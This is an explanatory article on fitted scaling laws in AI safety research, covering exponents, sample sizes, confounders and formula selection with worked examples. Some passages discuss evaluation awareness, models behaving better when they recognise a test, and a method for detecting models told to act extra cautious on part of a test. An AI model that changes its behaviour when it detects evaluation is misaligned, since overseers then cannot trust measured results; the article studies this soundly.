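# Curve-fitted laws in AI safety research and how much weight they deserve

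## What a fitted law is and why safety research uses them

A fitted law is a formula that researchers present as a general rule after choosing its constants to match a set of measurements. The best-known examples in AI research are scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size or to the amount of data or computing power used to train it. Safety researchers have applied the method to other properties, such as how often a model complies with a harmful request or how much extra training it takes to stop it from complying. Researchers often fit these laws to experiments on only a handful of model sizes, and people then apply the formulas to much larger models.

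### A small example

Suppose a laboratory trains five language models of increasing size with the same recipe, a series researchers call a scaling ladder. It gives each model the same set of harmful requests and records how often the model complies.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Measured failure rate (%) | Fitted value (%) | Residual (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40 | 40.0 | 0.0 |
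| 1 | 29 | 28.4 | +0.6 |
| 4 | 19 | 20.1 | −1.1 |
| 16 | 15 | 14.3 | +0.7 |
| 64 | 10 | 10.1 | −0.1 |

On ordinary axes, the five measurements form a curve that drops steeply and then flattens. On logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies a quantity instead of adding to it, they lie close to a straight line. A straight line on logarithmic axes represents a power law, y = a·x^b, because taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a + b·log x. The slope of the line, b, is called the scaling exponent.

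Between the two ends of the fitted line, model size grows 256-fold and the fitted failure rate falls from 40.0 to 10.1 per cent, about a quarter of its starting value. Dividing the logarithm of the failure-rate ratio by the logarithm of the size ratio gives the slope, −0.25. The constant a is the fitted rate at one billion parameters, 28.4 per cent. The law is therefore y = 28.4·N^(−0.25), with N in billions, which means a model sixteen times larger fails half as often.

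The functional form of a law is the type of equation chosen before any numbers are fitted, in this case a power law rather than an exponential or an S-curve. The constants a and b are the law's parameters, a word also used for the numbers inside a language model that training adjusts. A residual is the gap between a measurement and the fitted value, and the residual spread is the typical size of those gaps, here under one percentage point.

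The formula gives 17 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter model. This is interpolation, because the laboratory trained a smaller model and a larger one but not one of that size. Using the formula for a trillion-parameter model, which gives about 5 per cent, is extrapolation, because that model would be nearly sixteen times the size of the largest model in the table.

### Thresholds and boundaries

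If the models with 16 and 64 billion parameters instead failed on 3 and 2 per cent of requests, where a line through the three smaller models would give about 13 and 9, a researcher might announce a threshold, a size above which models abruptly start to refuse. The researcher could not tell from the data where between 4 and 16 billion parameters that threshold lies. If the researcher fits two straight segments instead of one line, the point where they meet is the breakpoint of the fitted curve.

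A real breakpoint claim appeared in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how poorly a base language model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR (Cotra and Denain, 2026), fitted a two-piece line to those figures. The line shows loss falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a breakpoint in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

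A phase boundary needs at least two inputs. The invented laboratory could vary both model size and the number of safety-training examples, and mark each combination as a pass if the model fails on fewer than 5 per cent of requests. The boundary is the line on the chart that separates the passes from the rest. If larger models need more examples, the line slopes upwards, and on logarithmic axes its slope is again an exponent.

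Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, builds a framework on a slope of this kind. He defines the "alignment burden" of a risk as the effort a given method needs to keep meeting a fixed safety target, and models it as B = a·N^α. If α is below 1, the burden grows more slowly than the model, and scaling helps. If α is above 1, the burden grows faster than the model, and the developer accumulates what he calls alignment debt. The dividing value is 1 only if the budget for safety work grows in proportion to N. As Canale points out, if the budget grows as N^β, the dividing value is β.

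### Summary, prediction and mechanism

The formula y = 28.4·N^(−0.25) can be read in three different ways. As a summary, it means that the failure rate in these five models fell along this line. As a prediction, it means that a trillion-parameter model from the same recipe will fail about 5 per cent of the time. As a description of a mechanism, it means that the failure rate falls because larger models draw finer distinctions between requests, and that multiplying model size by a given factor always removes the same share of the remaining confusions.

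The table is good evidence for the summary but rather weak evidence for the prediction. A rival formula, y = 4 + 24.1·N^(−0.32), which is a power law with a floor of 4 per cent, stays within about a point and a half of all five measurements. At a trillion parameters it predicts nearly 7 per cent, while the plain power law predicts 5. A laboratory with a safety limit of 6 per cent would release the model if it relied on the plain power law and hold it back if it relied on the rival.

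A run of successful predictions would not establish the mechanism either. Perhaps the laboratory used more safety data each time it trained a larger model, and the data caused the trend rather than the model's size. The line's predictions would stay accurate while that practice continued, but they would fail if someone trained a larger model with the old amount of safety data, as a developer in a hurry might. Evidence for a mechanism has to come from changing one suspected cause while holding the others fixed.

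The dispute over OpenAI's loss figures is a current example of the same gap. The two-piece line fairly summarises what OpenAI published, but it fits several explanations that imply different things about 2027. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. gw offers this as a default explanation without insisting on it. If it is right, the steep stretch is catching up and should end, whereas it could continue if research has become permanently faster. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out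 data.

### Why safety research wants such laws

The AI systems that worry safety researchers most are usually ones that nobody can test beforehand. Some do not exist yet. Others cost too much to build more than once. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) gives this as its reason for working from smaller runs, since a developer can typically afford to train its largest model only once. In other cases, the test itself could cause the accident, because finding out whether a model able to evade all human oversight would do so requires building it. Researchers therefore have to rely on small experiments, and a formula is the natural way to extrapolate from their results to larger systems.

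A second reason to use fitted laws is to set limits on AI development. A rule that tells developers where to stop has to specify a quantity and a value in advance. Pachocki proposed pretraining loss as a shared metric for this purpose. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone.

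Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he considers it an inadequate basis for a limit, mainly because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards to solve problems and write code. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also expects developers to game the loss measure and shift their effort into reinforcement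 learning, which he considers the riskier stage.

He objects to the step from the quantity that follows a law to the quantity that a safety rule is supposed to control, not to the laws for loss. Most safety uses of fitted laws include such a step.

### Where the method came from

For decades before language models became large, researchers had studied how error falls as training data increases. Villalobos (2023), in *Scaling laws literature review*, dates the modern work to 2017, when Hestness and colleagues found power laws relating error to the amount of training data in several domains. The exponents they measured were usually smaller than 1/2, while older theory had often suggested 1 or 1/2.

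*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) made the method famous. The team trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss fell as a power law in model size, data and computing power, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. The exponents were small, so doubling the number of parameters reduced the loss by only about 5%.

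Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and fitted a formula in two inputs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the final pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it is trained on. The other letters are constants.

- E is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor. Text is partly unpredictable, and no amount of training removes that part. The fitted value was 1.69.
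- A/N^α is the penalty for finite size. Even a perfectly trained model with N parameters falls short of the ideal, by an amount that shrinks as N grows. The fit gave A = 406.4 and α = 0.34.
- B/D^β is the penalty for finite training, since the model sees only a sample of text and takes a limited number of steps. The fit gave B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

The formula is useful because reducing either penalty draws on the same training budget. Training cost is roughly proportional to N times D, so a developer who wants a bigger model for the same money must train it on less text. Gopher, an earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the constants above, its size penalty is about 0.05 and its data penalty about 0.25, for a predicted loss of 1.99. A model a quarter of the size, with 1.4 trillion tokens, costs about as much to train and has a predicted loss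 of 1.94. Hoffmann and colleagues built that smaller model, named it Chinchilla, and found that it beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. The formula is now named after the model. Besiroglu and colleagues later found errors in the fit, which they reported in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024).

Chinchilla also overturned advice based on straight lines that had seemed to fit well. For ten times the computing power, Kaplan and colleagues' laws recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both equally, by a little over three times each. They traced part of the disagreement to the earlier experiments' use of one learning-rate schedule for every length of training, which understated how well short runs could do.

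These formulas have some basis in mechanism. Hoffmann and colleagues derived their three terms from a standard way of splitting up prediction error, but the theory they cite suggested exponents of about 1/2, while the fitted values were 0.34 and 0.28. Kaplan and colleagues compared their relations to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas without tracking its molecules, and hoped that someone would supply the underlying theory. They also calculated that two of their equations contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, so the laws had to fail at or before that point.

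The Chinchilla formula has a mixed record at prediction. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fitted it to all of one large set of Hoffmann's measurements, and it matched them well, including at the largest compute budgets. When they fitted it only to runs with small budgets and used it to predict runs with large ones, across a fifty-fold gap in compute, the match was worse. Their own formula, derived from a simplified model of the training process, extrapolated better in their experiments, at budgets up to a thousand times those in the fit. This is encouraging evidence that modelling the mechanism can help with prediction, though a simplified model can forecast well and still leave out most of what happens in real training.

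The method spread from loss to measures people care about more directly. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) uses small models to predict the benchmark scores of larger ones. The predictions came within 2 percentage points on four of eight tasks and were off by an average of 6.9 points on the other four. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) fits S-curves to forecast AI agents' performance from their release date or training compute. METR's trend in time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete, is probably the most widely quoted extension of the method. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) reviews over 50 studies across the wider field and concludes that the laws do not always carry over from one architecture or training strategy to another.

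An early fitted law for a safety property came from Gao and colleagues' 2022 work on over-optimisation, in which a model trained hard against a stand-in for human approval starts to do worse by the real standard. Canale has since collected reported trends for seven categories of risk. Some risks grow with model size, some shrink, and several do both depending on the method, though most of the comparisons involve only two to five sizes from one family of models. In his own reanalysis of public data, he found that the computing power needed to push attacks on a set of text classifiers below a 10 per cent success rate grows as N^0.60, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.42 to 0.78. By his definition, scaling helps with this risk, but the result covers only those classifiers and that defence.

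### What to ask of a fitted law

The questions below are best taken in order, because a bad answer to an early one tends to make the later ones pointless.

1. How many independent measurements stand behind the law? Five models from one recipe may be worth fewer than five.
2. Which other formulas fit the same data about as well, and by what rule did the researchers choose theirs?
3. How far could the constants move before the fit became noticeably worse?
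4. If the claim includes a threshold or a phase boundary, would a smooth curve do just as well?
5. Has anyone tested the formula on data that played no part in fitting it?
6. How have earlier laws of the same kind turned out?
7. Did the researchers fix their design and analysis in public before they saw the results, and did they publish enough for someone else to redo the fit?
8. What decision depends on the law, and what happens if the law is wrong?

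## Counting the independent measurements behind a law

Suppose the invented laboratory had put 2,000 harmful requests to each of its five models. It would have 10,000 answers but only five measurements for a law relating failure rate to model size, because it tested only five sizes. More requests would make each failure rate more precise, but no number of them could show how a sixth model would behave. With 2,000 unrelated requests, a measured rate of 10 per cent has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, and with 8,000 the margin is about 0.7.

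### Prompts, seeds and checkpoints

The requests may also be fewer than they look. Canale measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, on 2,000 test items. They came from only 55 questions, repeated with different invented users. A standard formula gives the effective sample size, the number of unrelated items that would carry the same information:

n_eff = n / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

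If the 2,000 items fall into 55 groups of about 36, and the correlation between answers within a group is assumed to be 0.5, they count as about 107 independent measurements. Canale's original interval for the sycophancy exponent, 0.52 to 1.27, ignored the uncertainty from the choice of questions. When he resampled the questions to account for it, the interval widened to 0.30 to 1.49.

The result of a training run depends partly on its random seed, which typically sets the model's starting weights and the order of its data. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) reports that changing the seed can move the loss by up to 3.5 per cent. Canale at first had one seed for his largest model, with 72 billion parameters, and the cost of correcting sycophancy seemed to jump at that size. The exponent fitted from 7 billion parameters upwards was 1.22, above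 his dividing value of 1. He then ran two more seeds, neither of which repeated the jump, and the exponent fell to 0.93.

Extra seeds average out random variation between runs, but they don't remove an error that every run of one size shares, such as one caused by a badly chosen learning rate. If the spread between sizes is 0.08 and the spread between seeds is 0.06, one seed per size gives a total spread of √(0.08² + 0.06²) = 0.10. Four seeds per size reduce it to 0.085, and adding more seeds can't reduce it below 0.08.

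Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, are a harder case. Choshen and colleagues fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to data from 485 models and found that including intermediate checkpoints made predictions much more accurate, provided the first tenth or so of training was left out. This makes sense for a law whose inputs are model size and amount of training text, because each checkpoint adds a new amount of text. But all the checkpoints of a run have the same model size, so even a hundred of them count as only one size when fitting the exponent for model size. An unlucky random seed also shifts all of a run's checkpoints together.

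Even a large and careful project can end with few data points. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models, 85 on each of three datasets. Their law relates loss to computing power for the best model at each of seven budgets, so the 85 models trained on each dataset yield seven points. The other runs were needed to identify the best models, but they do not add points to the fit.

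### How precisely a ladder fixes the exponent

Canale gives a formula for the precision of a slope in the protocol behind his preregistered studies. For m sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis over R decades (factors of ten), the 95 per cent interval extends this far on either side of the fitted exponent:

half-width = t(m−2) · σ / √Sxx

Sxx = (R ln 10)² · m(m+1) / [12(m−1)]

- σ is the residual spread in natural-log units. A σ of 0.1 means that measurements typically lie about 10 per cent above or below the line.
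- Sxx measures how widely the sizes are spread. It is the sum of their squared distances from the middle of the ladder, again in natural logs.
- t(m−2) is a multiplier from Student's t distribution. It allows for the fact that researchers must estimate σ from the same few points, after using up two of them on the line's slope and height. It is 12.7 for three sizes, 3.18 for five, and close to 1.96 for very many.

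For five sizes over two orders of magnitude, R ln 10 is 4.61 and Sxx is 21.2 × 30/48 = 13.3, so the half-width of the slope's 95% confidence interval is 3.18σ/3.64, or 0.87σ. For three sizes over one order of magnitude, Sxx is 2.65, so the half-width is 12.7σ/1.63, or about 7.8σ.

| Sizes | Decades | Half-width | Half-width if σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 7.8σ | ±0.78 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.9σ | ±0.39 |
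| 5 | 1 | 1.7σ | ±0.17 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.87σ | ±0.09 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.63σ | ±0.06 |

With σ = 0.1, a study of three sizes over one decade can estimate its exponent only to about ±0.78. If it reported −0.25, the true value could be anywhere from −1.03 to +0.53, and the researchers could not say whether failures fall or rise with size. The three points might still lie very close to the line on a chart. Most of the uncertainty comes from the multiplier, which is large because one spare point gives a very poor estimate of σ.

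The invented laboratory does better. Its five sizes cover 2.4 decades and its σ is just under 0.05, so its exponent of −0.25 has a half-width of about 0.035. This half-width is correct only if a straight line is the right form and the five residuals are independent.

The uncertainty in Canale's exponent of 0.60 for defending text classifiers depends on whether the measurements are independent. He had eight sizes over 2.5 decades, with two seeds at each and a large σ of 0.59, and his interval was ±0.18. If all the spread comes from random differences between seeds, applying the formula to the eight averages gives nearly the same interval, ±0.19. If it instead comes from differences between sizes, so that both seeds at a size deviate from the line together, the interval is ±0.27. Its upper end would then be 0.87 rather than 0.78, still below 1.

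### Model families and frontier models

Models from one developer usually share an architecture, training data and safety training, so their results tend to fall on the same side of a fitted line. Biologists have the same difficulty with species, which inherit traits from common ancestors. *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (2015) includes an example in which 16 species on a symmetrical family tree, with traits that drift at random, provide about as much information in a regression as 2.8 independent species. That figure does not apply to language models, whose similarities have other causes, but twenty models from three developers may also provide far fewer than twenty independent measurements.

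A law for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, shows how this can go wrong. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) built probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The probes separated test prompts from ordinary ones better in larger models, and the team reported a power law across 15 models from four families, some of which contributed only one or two sizes. They left out a fifth family, Qwen, whose results did not rise with size, because they thought Qwen models had probably seen test data in training.

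Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, compared models within families instead. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, scores for six sizes of Qwen 2.5 rose from 0.71 to 0.79, dropped to 0.69 at 7 billion parameters and ended at 0.73. Scores for three sizes of Gemma 2 fell steadily, from 0.76 at 2 billion parameters to 0.59 at 27 billion. Manek checked whether Qwen had memorised the test and found no sign of it. His models are not the ones in the original fit, and three Gemma scores are thin evidence too. Still, a law about language models in general ought to hold within a family, and this one failed in both families he could check.

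A line fitted to pooled data from several model families can slope upwards even when every family slopes downwards, if the largest models come from a high-scoring developer. Researchers can guard against this by fitting a separate line to each family. The sample size for any claim about untested families is then the number of families. Researchers can also resample whole families when they compute uncertainty. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) did this with 53 models from 31 families.

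Small samples of models can show strong correlations by chance. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared safety benchmarks for AI agents. In the first seven models, those better at recognising harmless behaviour seemed worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Removing a single developer's models from the full set could move the correlation to −0.22 or +0.39.

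Choosing models because they were at the frontier creates a different bias. Suppose ten laboratories release equally good models, and each measured score has a random error of about 2 points. The best score will be 3.1 points too high on average. If forty laboratories release models of the same quality the next year, the best score will be 4.3 points too high on average, and a line through the two records will show progress even though the models did not improve. Plotting only record-setting models also makes a falling trend impossible. The remedy is to state the selection rule and plot the other models as well.

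### What else changes with size

Even with enough independent models, a fitted law can measure something other than the effect of model size, most obviously differences in the training recipe. The classifiers in Canale's reanalysis belong to an open family called Pythia. The team that trained them gave the smallest model 60 rounds of practice against attacks and the largest 5, to spend similar computing power on each. The four smallest models did share a recipe. Fitted to those alone, Canale's exponent is 0.25 instead of 0.60, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the recipe caused the difference. Held and colleagues dealt with this problem in advance by making the learning rate and other settings explicit functions of model width and computing budget.

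Using the same judge or attacker for every model can create an apparent size effect where none exists. Two models, one ten times larger than the other, might both fail on 20 per cent of requests. If the judge catches 90 per cent of the small model's failures but only 45 per cent of the large model's subtler ones, the measured rates are 18 and 9 per cent. The fitted exponent is then −0.30, entirely because the judge misses more of the large model's failures. Canale recommends planting known failures to measure what share each evaluator catches at each size, and repeating the measurement with an attacker that grows along with the model. Any measure common to all the models carries some of this risk, including the human task times used to calculate METR's time horizons.

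If larger models recognise tests more often and behave better when they do, measured failure rates will fall with size even if the models' behaviour in ordinary use does not change. The evidence conflicts on how this awareness varies with size, so researchers have to check it in their own models, for instance by varying how test-like the prompts look and reporting the difference in failure rates.

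*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that partly helps. It flags models whose pattern of passes and failures is improbable given their overall score. At a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, the method caught at least 80 per cent of cases in which a prompt had told a model to be extra cautious on part of a test. Detecting a model that is more cautious on every item would need a different check, such as a comparison with its earlier scores. Models that hide their behaviour without instructions may also be harder to catch.

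### Safety scores that track capability

General capability is the most awkward confounder because it nearly always rises with model size. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined a dozen ability tests into one capability score and correlated it with safety benchmarks across about two dozen chat models. About half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. The correlation was 82 per cent for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 81 per cent for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Other safety scores got worse as capability rose, with correlations of −67 per cent for sycophancy and −87.5 per cent for a test that rewards ignorance of biological weapons. A power law fitted to ETHICS scores may therefore just describe how general capability grows with size.

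Later work has broadly confirmed this but added complications. Desai and colleagues ran 56 benchmarks and found that those for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, except for those measuring refusal of harmful requests and over-refusal of harmless ones. They also found that whether two benchmarks both used a language model as judge predicted their agreement better than whether they claimed to measure the same thing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single "safety" factor explained only 47 per cent of the differences between models on eight benchmarks, while three factors (strictness of refusal, truthfulness and handling of harm in context) explained 77 per cent. Fitting one law to "safety" as a whole therefore makes little sense.

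Correlations with capability are also calculated from small samples. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between a general-knowledge test and one safety measure in their first nine models, but it fell to 0.16 when they expanded the sample to 20.

Adjusting a trend for capability is close to useless when the trend covers only a few model sizes, although the usual advice is to report results both before and after adjusting. Capability rises almost in step with size, so the data hardly separate the two, and fitting a third constant to five models leaves only two degrees of freedom. Adjusting can also remove a real effect if larger models are safer because they understand more. Training models of the same size for different lengths of time is more informative because it changes capability while size stays fixed.

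### Targets never reached and rates near the limit

Some measurements give only a bound. Suppose a laboratory counts the safety examples that models of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 billion parameters need to reach a target, and the true numbers are 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000, which gives an exponent of 0.5. If the laboratory stops every run at 2,500 examples, the two largest models miss the target. Their counts are censored, meaning the laboratory knows only that they exceed 2,500. Ordinary least squares, which fits a line by minimising the squared gaps between points and line, cannot use a bound. Entering 2,500 for both models gives an exponent of 0.30. Dropping them leaves three sizes over 1.2 decades. With noisy data, dropping censored runs also tends to remove those near the limit that needed more examples by chance, while keeping those that needed fewer.

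Censored regression handles censored runs correctly. It chooses the constants that make all the observations most probable, and for a censored run it uses the probability that the cost exceeds the limit. If a model passed the target somewhere between two checkpoints, it uses the probability that the cost falls in that interval. Canale used this method for his classifiers. However, no method can estimate the constants if every run is censored. When the classifiers had trained against a weaker kind of attack, none met the 10 per cent target against the stronger one at any measured cost, and he reported no exponent.

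Saturation is the corresponding problem for rates. A failure rate must lie between 0 and 100 per cent, but a power law is not confined to that range. The invented laboratory's formula predicts more than 100 per cent for any model under about 6.5 million parameters. A test also stops distinguishing between models when their scores are near the limits. In one jailbreak test by Wang and colleagues, 11 of 22 models refused every request, and the researchers had to average over three kinds of attack to spread out the scores. In the statistical model used by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the information in a test item is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the chance of passing it. An item that a model passes 99 per cent of the time gives about a twenty-fifth as much information as one it passes half the time.

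Fitting a line by least squares on logarithmic axes has two problems. First, a failure rate of zero has no logarithm, so researchers drop any model with no failures or add a small constant. If that model is at the end of the series, this choice can largely determine the slope, even though zero failures in 200 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5 per cent. Second, least squares gives every point equal weight, although with 200 requests the random error in the logarithm of a 1 per cent rate is about eight times that of a 40 per cent rate. Binomial regression avoids both problems by modelling the number of failures out of the number of attempts, which lets it include zeros directly and give noisier points less weight. It does not correct for a scoring rule that turns gradual improvement into a jump.

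## Choosing between rival formulas

The invented laboratory's power law has an R² of 0.995 on logarithmic axes, which looks like strong evidence for it. R² is the share of the variation in the measurements that a fitted curve accounts for:

R² = 1 − RSS/TSS

R² is 1 − RSS/TSS, where RSS is the sum of the squared gaps between the measurements and the curve, and TSS is the same sum for a flat line through the average. The rival formula with a floor of 4 per cent has an R² of 0.992 on the same five points. The two formulas give different forecasts for larger models, and R² cannot show which is right.

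### Why a high R² is weak evidence

The laboratory's failure rates fell by three quarters from the smallest model to the largest, so almost any smooth falling curve would fit them better than a flat line and account for most of the variation.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, discuss a related kind of law, which describes how often events of each size occur, such as wars by death toll. They note that a low R² would count against a power law, but that researchers rarely get a low R² whatever the true form, so a high R² is only weak evidence for one. A lognormal curve, for example, can look like a power law over many orders of magnitude.

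The pattern of the residuals is more useful than R². If the measurements lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle, the true curve probably bends, however high R² is. Researchers have to fit the rival formulas as well to find out which way it bends.

| Formula | Constants | Shape on logarithmic axes | Beyond the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, a·N^(−b) | 2 | Straight | Keeps falling at the same slope |
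| Exponential, a·e^(−N/s) | 2 | Flat, then ever steeper | Soon falls to almost nothing |
| S-curve, 100/(1 + (N/s)^b) | 2 | Flat near 100 per cent, then straight | Falls like a power law |
| Lognormal | 3 | A parabola | Falls faster and faster |
| Power law with an offset, c + a·N^(−b) | 3 | Straight, then levels off | Never falls below c |
| Broken power law | 4 or more | Straight pieces that meet at a bend | Follows the last piece |

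The choice of formulas to try should reflect what is known about the quantity being measured. A failure rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, which is a reason to try the S-curve. If some requests are so ambiguous that every model will mishandle a few of them, an offset is plausible. Villalobos describes a similar pattern in pretraining loss, which starts near the level of random guessing, falls as a power law and then levels off. A plain power law fits only the middle stretch, and a series of models that lies entirely within that stretch shows little sign of the levelling off.

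### AIC, BIC and cross-validation

A formula with more constants nearly always fits better, because each constant gives it another way to bend towards the points. Selection rules correct for this. For least-squares fits with roughly normal residuals, the usual criteria are the Akaike information criterion (AIC), its small-sample version (AICc) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k

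AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln n

Here n is the number of independent measurements and k is the number of constants, including the variance of the errors.

1. Fit every candidate to the same points, with residuals on the same scale. An RSS in squared percentage points is not comparable with one in squared logarithms.
2. Count the constants. A plain power law has k = 3 (a, b and the error variance), and a power law with an offset has k = 4.
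3. Calculate the criterion for each candidate. The lowest value wins.
4. Look at the margin. A gap of less than about 2 is a poor reason to discard the loser.

AIC favours the formula expected to be most accurate on new measurements of the same kind. On average, a formula fits the points used to choose its constants better than it fits new ones, and the 2k term estimates the difference. That estimate is too small when n is only a few times k, so AIC tends to favour formulas with too many constants. AICc adds a correction that is very large for very small samples and negligible for large ones.

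Unlike AIC, BIC estimates which candidate formula is most probable given the data. If the true formula is on the list, BIC will almost certainly find it given enough data, whereas AIC keeps some chance of choosing a formula that is too elaborate. But BIC, like AIC, is a large-sample approximation. It is stricter than AIC only when there are at least eight data points, because its penalty per parameter is ln n, compared with 2 for AIC.

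Cross-validation needs no formula for penalizing extra parameters. In the leave-one-out version, the researcher removes one point, fits each candidate to the rest, predicts the missing point and repeats this for every point. The researcher then chooses the candidate with the smallest prediction errors. With few points, the choice can depend on one or two of them. Most of the predictions are also interpolations, so this is a much easier test than predicting results for larger models.

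All of these methods go wrong if the points are not independent. Suppose a researcher has six model sizes with 20 checkpoints each and treats them as 120 independent measurements. AICc would then favour adding an offset even if it reduced the squared error by less than 2 per cent. In cross-validation, a removed checkpoint is easy to predict from its neighbours in the same run, so the researcher should remove whole runs or whole model families instead.

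The criteria also rank only the formulas being compared. Clauset and colleagues found two data sets, on personal wealth and on the sizes of web downloads, where the power law fitted better than the alternatives they tried but still fitted badly.

### An example with six points

In this invented example, the true failure rate is 4 + 16·N^(−0.5) per cent, with N in billions of parameters. The laboratory does not know this formula, and its measurements differ from the true values by up to 5 per cent.

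| Model size (billions) | Measured (%) | Plain power law (%) | With an offset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 35.0 | 30.4 | 35.9 |
| 1 | 21.0 | 20.5 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 13.8 | 12.1 |
| 16 | 7.7 | 9.3 | 8.0 |
| 64 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| 256 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 5.0 |

Fitting the plain power law to the logarithms of the rates gives 20.5·N^(−0.285), with an R² of 0.96. The measurements lie above this curve at both ends and below it in the middle. Fitting the formula with an offset gives 3.98 + 16.05·N^(−0.495), which is very close to the true formula. The offset reduces the residual sum of squares about 19-fold, from 0.104 to 0.0056.

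The plain power law nevertheless has the lower AICc. With six points, the total penalty is 6 + 24/2 = 18 for k = 3 and 8 + 40/1 = 48 for k = 4. To offset the difference, the misfit term, 6·ln(RSS/6), would have to fall by more than 30, which requires the squared error to shrink by a factor of more than e^5, or about 148. The misfit term actually falls by only 17.6, so the plain power law's AICc is lower by about 12.

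The other rules favour the formula with an offset. Its AIC and BIC are each better than the plain power law's by about 16 points. In leave-one-out cross-validation, it typically misses the removed point by about 7 per cent, compared with about 22 per cent for the plain power law.

AIC and BIC are appropriate here, but they are unreliable with six points. If the plain power law were true, AIC would still add an unnecessary constant about 36 per cent of the time and BIC about 38 per cent. These estimates treat the extra constant as an ordinary linear parameter. AICc would add one only about once in 4,000 times, but this strictness also makes it miss most real complexity.

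The choice of formula matters for the forecast. At a trillion parameters, the plain power law predicts a failure rate of 2.9 per cent and the formula with an offset predicts 4.5 per cent. No model from this recipe would ever get below 4 per cent, but the plain power law implies that a developer could reach any target by building a large enough model.

### How many points a choice needs

The penalty is so large because the correction divides by n − k − 1, which is only 1 for the offset formula with six data points. The table below gives the factor by which adding an offset must reduce the squared error before each criterion prefers the offset formula.

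| Points | AICc penalty, plain | AICc penalty, offset | Factor, AICc | Factor, AIC | Factor, BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | undefined | none suffices | 1.49 | 1.38 |
| 6 | 18 | 48 | 148 | 1.40 | 1.35 |
| 7 | 14 | 28 | 7.4 | 1.33 | 1.32 |
| 8 | 12 | 21.3 | 3.2 | 1.28 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 10 | 16 | 1.8 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 1.17 | 1.11 | 1.16 |

If a study with five or six model sizes reports that "AICc selected a power law", the result is therefore very weak evidence about the shape of the curve, because with so few points AICc would almost always pick the simple form. With five points, AICc is undefined for the offset formula. Villalobos's version of a broken power law with one bend has six constants besides the error variance, so it needs at least nine points.

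In the six-point example, the scatter would have to fall to about 1.5 per cent of each rate before AICc favoured the formula with the offset. Measuring a 5 per cent failure rate that precisely takes about 80,000 independent requests, and more requests would not reduce the differences between training runs. With a seventh model size, the offset would have to reduce the sum of squared residuals by a factor of only 7.4, instead of 148.

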